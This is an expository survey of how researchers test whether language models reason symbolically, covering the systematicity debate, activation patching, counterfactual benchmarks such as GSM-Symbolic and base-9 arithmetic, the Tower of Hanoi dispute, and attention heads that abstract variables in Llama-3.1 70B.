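# Tests for Symbolic Reasoning in Language Models and the Limits Set by Closed Models

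## What symbolic reasoning means and what a test of it needs

Symbolic reasoning means rearranging discrete units according to rules that depend on how the units are arranged, not on what they stand for. The usual examples are long addition, formal proof and running a computer program. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do all of these, yet they contain no obvious units of this kind. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical operations, trained to predict the next piece of a text. It stores information about a sentence as long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers disagree about whether anything in these vectors works like a symbol, and have devised a range of experiments to find out. Philosophers and psychologists had the same disagreement about the human mind in the 1980s, and most of the vocabulary comes from that debate.

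### Symbols, roles and fillers

A symbol is a discrete unit that keeps its identity wherever it appears and is handled by rules that don't depend on its particular content. The word "cats" is the same unit in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and the English rule that puts the subject before the verb applies to either animal. The two sentences differ only in their arrangement, which can be described by listing the positions, called roles (subject, verb, object), and the items that occupy them, called fillers. In the first sentence, *cats* fills the subject role and *dogs* fills the object role, and in the second they are swapped.

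A variable is a placeholder, such as x in an equation or "subject of the sentence" in a grammar. Variable binding links it to the item that currently fills it. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) explains that ordinary computers bind variables with addressable memory, in which the variable points to a location that holds the value. The same instruction then works for any value.

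A vector has no obvious separate locations for the subject and object of a sentence. Suppose a network encodes *cats* as [1, 3], *chase* as [2, 0] and *dogs* as [4, 1], and encodes a sentence by adding the vectors of its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to [7, 4], because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that losing this information would be just as bad for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or for "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

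One solution is to give every combination of word and role its own vector, so that *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* are separate entries and the sums for the two sentences differ. But these two vectors need not have anything in common, so the network has no unit for *cats* that appears in both sentences. This scheme also needs 30,000 unrelated vectors to represent 10,000 nouns in three roles. The alternative is to keep one vector for *cats* and one for *subject* and combine them by a fixed operation, as in a tensor product representation, which multiplies the two. Both schemes capture word order, but only the second is symbolic, because its parts are reusable. When a network has already seen the word-role pairs in a sentence, its answers may not reveal which scheme it uses.

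### The dispute over systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that a symbol system's complex representations must have parts, and that the meaning of the whole must follow from the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The system's processes must also respond to that arrangement. For example, a machine with the rule "from P & Q, write P" gets from "A & B" to "A", and the same rule takes it from "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" to "(A or B or C)". They also required that the structure cause the behaviour, so a system that contains structured expressions but doesn't use their structure does not qualify. A symbol-like pattern in a language model's vectors therefore proves little until someone shows that the model's output depends on it.

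Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument was about what they called systematicity. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an English phrase book might well have gaps here, since any page can be learned without the rest. Native speakers' lack of such gaps is to be expected if thoughts are built from reusable parts. It is hard to explain if each thought is a single node in a network, because an engineer could wire up one node and leave out the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn also rejected the *cats-as-subject* scheme for this reason, using "John-agent" and "John-patient" as their examples. They concluded that the mind is a symbol system, and that a neural network might implement it but would then be a theory of the hardware.

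The argument assumed that connectionists, who advocated neural-network theories of mind, did not use structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had often tried to build structure into their networks, so this could not be the main point of disagreement. Other critics disputed the argument's premises. Some held that specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, and others that people are less systematic than the two claimed.

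The psychologist Gary Marcus shifted the argument to learning. People can apply a rule to items they have never seen. For example, someone told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" infers "frum". In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that the neural networks popular at the time could represent such rules but could not learn to extend them beyond the space covered by their training examples. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, gives an example in which a learner sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000. Asked what goes with 1111, people say 1111. But every training string ended in 0, so the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the data equally well and gives 1110. Marcus reports that some networks give this answer.

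Marcus's remedy was to build in machinery for operating on variables, and in 2025 he was still arguing for hybrids of networks and symbolic programs, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. The 1998 result concerned feedforward and simple recurrent networks, though, and today's language models have a different design. In *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus calls it an empirical question whether a given network manipulates symbols. He splits the question into separate hypotheses that a mind represents relations between variables, that it has recursively structured representations, and that it distinguishes individuals from kinds, so a model could satisfy one and fail another.

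Language models have since weakened the case from behaviour. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks now match people on the abilities that once counted as proof of symbols, if both are held to the same standard. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. The paper infers that such abilities no longer show that the human mind is symbolic, since a network with no built-in symbols also has them. But the network may have acquired symbols during training. The behaviour is consistent with a network that has symbols and with one that doesn't, so the paper calls for more diagnostic tasks and for research on what happens inside the networks.

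### Three positions on networks and symbols

Eliminativism is the view that a theory of thinking can drop symbols altogether. On this view, rules may be a handy summary of what a network does, but they do not describe the process. Implementationalism is the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it implements one. In the strict sense Smolensky (1988) uses in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, a network implements a symbolic program only if the program exactly and completely describes what the network does at that level, just as the text of a Lisp program exactly describes a computer that runs it.

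Smolensky rejected both views and proposed a position between them, limitivism, which holds that networks approximate symbol systems. He drew an analogy with physics. Newtonian mechanics is, strictly speaking, false if quantum theory is true, but it still explains the motion of everyday bodies because its laws emerge mathematically from the deeper theory as masses become large and speeds small. Symbolic laws would emerge similarly from a network as the number of units or the learning time grows towards infinity and the overlap between stored vectors shrinks to zero. The name refers both to these mathematical limits and to the limited range of cases in which the symbolic account holds.

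These views predict different experimental results. If a model implements a symbol system exactly, exchanging one internal symbol for another should change its answer correctly every time, provided the experimenter has located the symbol properly. If eliminativism is right, no such exchange should work reliably on new cases. Limitivism predicts that exchanges will usually work. McCoy and colleagues prefer it partly because their edits to a language model's internal states succeeded in most cases and failed in some. But this prediction is easy to satisfy, since an exact symbol system studied with imperfect tools would also produce a mixture of successes and failures. McCoy and colleagues also leave open which limit matters (their candidates include more training, larger networks and higher numerical precision). Finding that the exceptions become rarer as a network grows or trains for longer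 would be stronger evidence for limitivism.

### How a transformer processes a text

Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It converts each token into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained has 12 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per position.

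Each layer contains attention heads (eight in that model). A head copies information between token positions, and in models of this type it copies only from earlier positions to later ones. While processing "cats chase dogs", a head might copy something about *cats* to the position of *chase*, so that the residual stream there carries information about both words. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. The model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights are set by training and stay the same for every input. Wu and colleagues compare the residual stream to a memory that heads can read from and write to, which would let a transformer bind variables without being designed to.

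At the final position the model converts the residual stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total. The log-probability of a token *a* with logit z(a) is therefore

log p(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp z(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. This is useful in practice. A model may answer "Rome" to two different prompts, and the log-probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" will still reveal that it came much closer to "Paris" on one of them.

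### Activation patching

Reading activations can show that a piece of information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers replace some activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. This is activation patching, also known as interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". With the Colosseum as the "clean" prompt and the Louvre as the "corrupted" one, the procedure goes like this:

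1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record how strongly it favours "Rome" over "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, such as the residual stream at the landmark's name in the fifth layer, overwrite the activations with the saved ones. Let the rest of the computation proceed as normal.
4. Record the preference again, and repeat the procedure for other places.

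Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch. The patch has then restored (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%, of the difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) computes this fraction for every layer and token position to study how models count the letters in a word.

What a patch can detect depends on the prompts. If two prompts are both in English and both ask for a location, components that handle grammar or the idea of place have much the same activations in each run, so patching them changes little. To study binding, the prompts should contain the same items in different roles. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which calls for "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The two people are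 the same and only their roles have changed, so a successful patch has moved information about who receives the milk. If the experimenter had changed "Mary" to "Alice" instead, the patch might have moved only a name.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer, which raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back. An experimenter who ran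 only this test would attribute the whole computation to the neuron. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run identifies the head, the neuron and both word vectors, because the model needs each of them to produce the answer. Redundancy can instead make a component look less important than it is. Some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

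In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) also found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric and corruption method could change how results were interpreted. They suspect that some corruptions push a model into states unlike its normal ones. Even a clean, repeatable success shows only that a place in the model carries information the answer depends on, not what form that information takes. A patch that moves *cats* from subject to object would succeed whether the model binds a reusable representation of *cats* to a reusable role or keeps an unrelated vector for each word-role pair.

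### Degrees of access

Patching requires access that is unavailable for many models. An experimenter who can only send prompts and read answers can still run behavioural tests, which use only inputs and outputs. Log-probabilities also measure how close the model came to giving another answer. Access to activations and weights allows internal tests, including patching, in which the experimenter reads or changes what happens inside the model. The fullest access also includes the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

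A company offers a closed model only through its own interface, so outsiders get text and at best some log-probabilities. With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download the weights, tokenizer and architecture and run the model. McCoy and colleagues used seven open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Meta's Llama-3.1-8b. The download does not include the training data, and without it even simple behavioural tests are less reliable. Marcus's string 1111, for example, is a good test only if the learner has never seen it paired with an answer. Wu and colleagues could be sure of this for their own test items because they generated all 500,000 of their programs and set aside 49,000 for testing. Someone testing a commercial model usually has to guess whether the test items were in its training data.

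### The rival explanation

At any of these levels, an experiment is evidence for symbols only to the extent that a model without symbolic structure would have given a different result. Correct answers might come from a model that has memorised the cases, or from one using a shortcut, such as writing 0 at the end, that happens to agree with the real rule on every item tried. A successful edit to a model's internal states might work because the model stores separate entries such as *cats-as-subject*. A good experiment includes a case where the alternative and a symbol system would give different results, usually a combination of role and filler that is new to the model or to the tool that analyses it.

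A language model's failure on a long or unusual problem may not show that it lacks symbolic rules, because a symbol system with too little working memory might fail too. Most people, for example, stumble over "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory rather than a missing rule, since people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which is also recursive.

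## Changing the surface of a problem and keeping its structure

Anyone who can send prompts to a closed model can test it for symbolic rules by taking a problem it solves and changing the names, numbers, wording or size while keeping the logical form. A model that applies a rule regardless of content should do as well on the new version, while one that relies on having seen similar problems should do worse, especially when the new version is unusual.

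### A worked example

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks double Friday's number. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Suppose three solvers all get this right. The first understands the story and applies the rules of arithmetic. The second has memorised the answer. The third has learned the recipe *a + b + 2a* for stories like this one, together with a habit of subtracting any number that comes with a word like "smaller". Two changes to the problem separate them:

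| Version | Follows the rules | Recalls the answer | Recipe and cue words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| 30 kiwis on Friday, 45 on Saturday | 135 | 190 | 135 |
| Original, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average | 190 | 190 | 185 |

Changing the numbers exposes only a solver that memorised the answer, and adding the irrelevant remark about small kiwis exposes only one that reacts to cue words. A solver that did neither, but used a fixed recipe for that kind of story, would pass both tests. Only a story that the recipe didn't fit would distinguish it from a solver that follows general rules. Passing a test is therefore evidence only against shortcuts that would have failed it.

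The version with the small kiwis comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which reports that OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both answered 185.

### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with variables for the names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each question. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the distribution of its scores on the new versions, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Critics dispute whether these drops are statistically significant, and Mirzadeh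 and colleagues concede that the results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

Irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy much more, from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 80.7% to 18.0% for the small model Phi-3-mini. Adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the remark, made little difference for most models. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

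Some of these errors have another possible explanation. Numbers in school problems usually matter, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis are meant to be left out, and then do correct arithmetic on the wrong reading. Other errors are harder to explain this way. In one problem, the task was to find what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies, and the text mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

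### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the conventions of a task instead of its details. In base 10, 25 + 37 = 62. In base 9 the same digits add up to 63, because 5 + 7 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The procedure for adding and carrying is the same, but someone who has memorised base-10 sums will write 62. The study had 11 tasks of this kind, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that counts list positions from 1. To check that a model had understood the new convention, the researchers also asked it a much easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9.

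GPT-4 passed that check 90% of the time. Without written steps, it added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When asked to think step by step, it scored 98.2% and 38.6%. Without written steps, it did better in bases 8 (82.3%) and 16 (63.0%) than in base 9, and those bases are common in computing and so probably in its training data. A general procedure for addition should not depend on how often people write about a base. But 16 worked examples in the prompt raised the base-9 score to 88.4%, which is hard to explain if the model only had a table of base-10 sums. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also admit that the changed tasks may be somewhat harder in themselves.

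One of their tasks was to judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises. When they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense, GPT-4's accuracy when writing out its reasoning steps fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. Models were also more likely to be right when the correct verdict matched the model's own judgment of whether the conclusion was true.

People have the same weakness, which psychologists call belief bias. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. Replacing roses with dogs shows that the argument is invalid. Wu, Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that people can apply a rule to unfamiliar material if they have enough time. If a content effect proved that a model had no symbolic rules, it would prove the same about people. The effect could also arise in a mind that has such rules but sometimes uses a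 faster method instead.

Nonsense words remove the beliefs altogether. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) wrote logic problems in plain English and again in Lewis Carroll's vocabulary, so that "A human chased a donkey that chased it" became "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". They tested nine models in July and August 2025. On average, the models picked out the valid conclusions 81.1% of the time in English and 82.8% in nonsense. They translated sentences into logical formulas correctly 68.1% of the time in English and 66.0% in nonsense. Rules that ignore content would produce similarly close scores.

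The same models did badly at constructing countermodels, which are small imaginary worlds in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. A countermodel for the argument about roses could contain two things that both need water, where only the first is a flower and "rose" refers to the second. GPT-4o scored 87.0% at judging validity and 10.0% at constructing countermodels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96.0% and 13.0%. Rabern and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models rely on surface patterns. Their nonsense-word result is evidence against reliance on patterns in vocabulary, but models could still rely on the order of words like "all", "if" and "not", which the translation preserves. A person might also be good at judging arguments without having learned to build a countermodel. Of the nine models, only Qwen3-32B did well at both tasks, scoring 97.0% on validity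 and 89.0% on countermodels. Its written reasoning was on average 7.5 times as long as that of the others.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Told that *abcd* changes to *abce* and asked to change *ijkl* the same way, most people answer *ijkm*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed university students on most types of these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with made-up alphabets. If *e* and *m* trade places, the letter after *l* is *e*, so the last letter of *ijkl* should become *e*, but a solver that uses the usual alphabet will write *m*.

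On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse, especially when arbitrary symbols replaced the letters. On puzzles with one extra complication, such as a reversed string, people's scores also dropped sharply with the symbol alphabets. Overall, people averaged 35.8% on these harder puzzles and GPT-4 averaged 27.1%.

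Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to a paper by Lewis and Mitchell, and to similar findings by other critics, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces a solver to work out each letter's position in a list, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up positions. Its accuracy on 120 puzzles was about the same as people's. Of its errors, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

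Trouble with counting may not explain all of the models' errors. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet when asked directly, although this is easier than doing it in the middle of a puzzle. They also tested grids of digits with one cell missing. GPT-4 scored 81.0% when the gap was in the bottom right corner and 47.7% when it could be anywhere, while people's scores rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4's drop shows a real weakness, but the format may be the cause, since a program that continues texts would naturally write its answer at the end. Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols tests more directly whether a rule ignores content. GPT-4 still scored 79.2% on that test, which left out puzzles that depend on numerical order.

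### The Tower of Hanoi

Testers can also make a problem longer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third, spare peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the *n* − 1 back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The same rule works for any number of disks, so someone who knows it and makes no mistakes can solve the puzzle at any size.

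*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on this puzzle and three others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves). Models began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves), and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero. As the models approached this point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps, but noted that the research team mostly had no access to the models' internal states.

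*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised several objections. It correctly pointed out that the study had counted unsolvable versions of its River Crossing puzzle as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, and six or more pairs cannot do so with a boat for three. The comment also objected that long lists of moves might not fit into the permitted output. At about 10 tokens per move, however, eight disks need only about 2,600 of the 64,000 tokens allowed, and even 12 disks fit. In a revised version, Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that the models were cutting their answers short.

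The comment also reported that several models solved the puzzle with 15 disks when asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Only a few trials support this, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses the comment as an error-ridden joke and defends the Apple study. He cites a robotics experiment at Tufts University in which a system with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. The result supports building planners into robots, but it does not show whether a language model has acquired something similar through training.

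*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) found that each side was partly right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

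A model could also have the right method and carry it out imperfectly. Lawsen calculates that if each token has a 99.99% chance of being right, an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than a 37% chance of containing no errors. At 99.9% per token, the chance is below 0.005%. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation, which treats errors as independent, did not fit real models well. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. This gives the formula

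accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is its incomplete version, c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q = 2 it simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. An extra disk roughly doubles the length of the Hanoi solution, so three more disks would be enough to go from near-perfect scores to near-total failure without any change of method.

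Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with about 200,000 answers from three models on eight tasks. The formula fit very well in most cases and failed completely in one, and they saw some signs that models switch between methods in arithmetic. Noise would explain why the algorithm in Apple's prompt did not help, since a model that already has the method gains nothing from seeing it in the prompt. Noise does not easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a mistake within the first 50 moves with 12 disks but made more than 100 correct moves with 10. The same method with the same noise should do about equally well on the first 50 moves of either puzzle. A good fit also does not prove that the method is symbolic, because errors could build up in a non-symbolic method too.

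Engineers can work around the noise by splitting a task into small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a 2025 system that used this method to complete the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. Some of the structure came from outside the network, so the result is better evidence about the whole system than about the model.

### What a proof of an open theorem shows

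Most of these scores come from models that are now one to three years old. Models from late 2026 prove major open theorems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) mentions OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem, as a sign that models can combine what they have learned in new ways. A model cannot prove an open theorem by recalling its proof, because no proof exists yet. If the hypothesis in *GSM-Symbolic* is a claim about what language models can do, it is false of the late 2026 models.

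Language models could still be producing long proofs by relying on similarity to their training data. A long proof consists of many small steps, and each may resemble steps in the training data even if the whole proof resembles nothing there. A system that generates many attempts and discards those that fail a check can arrive at a valid proof even if the attempts came from loose similarity. Experiments on small networks have also produced models with equal accuracy and different internal mechanisms. A long proof must use each variable and definition consistently, which makes it more likely that the model keeps track of them internally, although the text of the proof could provide part of that record.

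### Reasoning on the page

A model that adds 25 and 37 in base 9 might write "5 + 7 is twelve, so write 3 and carry 1". The carried 1 is now a token in the text, a discrete unit that stays the same until the model can read it back at the next column. A person doing long division on paper stores intermediate results in the same way. Each step can then be simple enough to do with a memorised table of single-digit sums. The model and its text together follow a symbolic procedure, even if the activations contain nothing like a symbol for the carried digit.

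Testers can forbid written reasoning, which forces the model to do the work in its activations. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 this way. On five language and strategy benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored between 1% and 63%. A low score under this restriction doesn't rule out a symbolic method, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a symbolic method that needs more steps than the layers allow will also fail. With a closed model, testers may not know whether the restriction worked, because the company can hide reasoning and tool use from users.

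Letting a model write and run code moves even more of the work out of the network. Koplow and colleagues asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and new data, and must work out what the known terms contribute to each data point before it can identify the next term. Contributions combine by exclusive-or, so if the known terms give 1 and the data point is labelled 0, the next term must give 1. This reasoning is the same at every step, but the number of known terms keeps growing. Without tools, accuracy collapsed as that number grew, sooner in small models than in leading ones. Accuracy did not collapse when the models could write and run code. A model that writes a correct program for the step has the rule in some form, but the computer running the program binds the variables.

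Even when the network writes out each step of an addition, it has to do something that looks like symbol handling. To add the next column, it must find the right two digits and the carried 1 in what it has written, and their positions change from problem to problem. It might use a general mechanism that finds an item by its role, or a large collection of learned patterns for familiar layouts. Both would produce the same written steps, so distinguishing them requires examining the attention heads that retrieve the digits.

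## Finding the attention heads that follow an abstract pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, searched for a general mechanism of this kind in Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model with 64 attention heads in each of its 80 layers. They chose a much simpler task than addition so they could follow a complete solution from input to answer. They concluded that some heads turn tokens into variables, others predict the next variable, and a third group turns that variable back into a token.

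### Continuing a pattern of random tokens

The model sees two complete examples of a pattern and has to finish a third:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The answer is "ks", because the examples follow the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. If the examples were "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege" and "ptest ^ yi ^ yi", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "ixe". The researchers picked the tokens at random and used different ones in each line. Llama-3.1 70B gave the right answer 95% of the time.

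A memorised association links particular tokens, such as "Eiffel" and "Tower". The training data is unlikely to link "ks" and "ixe", and any such link would favour the same answer under both patterns. The model can't have memorised the prompts either, since a vocabulary of 72,000 tokens allows more than 5 billion pairs in the last line alone.

Induction heads, a common mechanism for repeating text in transformers, also fail here. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The prompt ends with "^", which earlier came before "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", but never before "ks", so an induction head would not copy "ks".

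The patterns come from an experiment that Marcus and three colleagues published in 1999. They played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up sentences, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li" for ABA or "ga ti ti" and "li na na" for ABB. They then played sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants attended longer to the pattern they had not heard. The infants could not have relied on which syllables tend to follow which, because all the test syllables were new. Marcus concluded that infants can learn rules about variables.

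Large replications have not found the effect. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* reports that 96 infants in four laboratories showed no difference in looking time when they heard the original recordings. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025) tested 839 infants in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. Yang and colleagues cite the original infant study as a precedent for using this task to detect symbol processing. That study is now weak evidence about infants, but the reasoning about new items still applies to language models.

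### The three proposed stages

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones. It then copies a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to the positions where query and key match best. Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three steps:

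1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work at the third item of each example. The query at the second "iac" matches the key at the first "iac". The value there does not encode "iac" but its place in the line, so the head writes something like "same as the first item" into the residual stream. This marks the third item as an A. In an ABB example, the head would write "same as the second item", marking it as a B.
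2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the last "^" of the prompt. They copy the variable from the third item of each example, which gives the prediction that an A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use this prediction as a query, find the A in the unfinished line and copy its token, "ks".

In the last step, the variable works as a pointer, as variables do in an ordinary computer. For this to work, the model must have linked A to "ks" in the unfinished line. Yang and colleagues assumed that the model does this through a binding mechanism described in earlier research.

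The idea for the first step came from the abstractor, a transformer modified so that its attention passes on the relations between tokens but not the tokens themselves. Llama has no such built-in component, so if it has symbol abstraction heads, they developed during training.

### Separating the variable from the token

A patch that changes the model's answer from "ks" to "ixe" might have moved a variable or simply moved the token "ixe". Yang and colleagues used two pairs of prompts to tell these apart (the separators are left out here):

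| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable pair, target | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Variable pair, source | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Token pair, target | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Token pair, source | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

Both prompts in the variable pair have the answer "ks", but "ks" is the A in the target and the B in the source. If a patch copies the variable from the source, the model will predict "ixe", the B in the target's unfinished line. A patch that copied only the source's answer would leave the prediction as "ks". In the token pair, both prompts follow ABA, so copying the variable should change nothing, while copying the token should change "ks" to "ixe".

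The causal mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model from the original answer *o* towards the answer *e* that the hypothesis predicts:

s = [z′(e) − z′(o)] − [z(e) − z(o)],

where z is a logit before the patch and z′ is the same logit after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits before a patch are 14 for "ks" and 9 for "ixe", and that patching one head changes them to 13.3 and 9.5. The score is

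s = (9.5 − 13.3) − (9 − 14) = −3.8 + 5 = 1.2.

The model would still answer "ks", but "ks" would drop from about 148 times as likely as "ixe" to about 45 times. The score can therefore detect heads that contribute to an answer without determining it.

To find symbol abstraction heads, the researchers used the variable pair and patched each head at the third item of the examples. For symbolic induction heads, they used the same pair but patched at the last "^". For retrieval heads, they patched at the last "^" but used the token pair. They averaged the scores over 200 pairs of prompts, half for each pattern. With 5,120 heads, some would score well by chance, so they recomputed the scores 5,000 times, randomly swapping the patched and unpatched results each time. They kept only heads that scored above a threshold set so that there was less than a 5% chance of any head passing it by luck.

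Relatively few heads passed. Heads that moved the variable at the third items were mostly in early layers, heads that moved it at the last "^" were in middle layers, and heads that moved the token were in later layers, which is the order the hypothesis requires.

### Checking how the heads work

The score identifies heads that affect the answer, but a head could do so differently than proposed. Yang and colleagues therefore examined where each group copied from, and the results all fit the proposal. The symbol abstraction heads copied to the third item of each example, mainly from the first item in ABA examples and from the second in ABB examples. The symbolic induction heads copied from the third items of the examples. The retrieval heads copied from the first item of the unfinished line under ABA and from the second under ABB.

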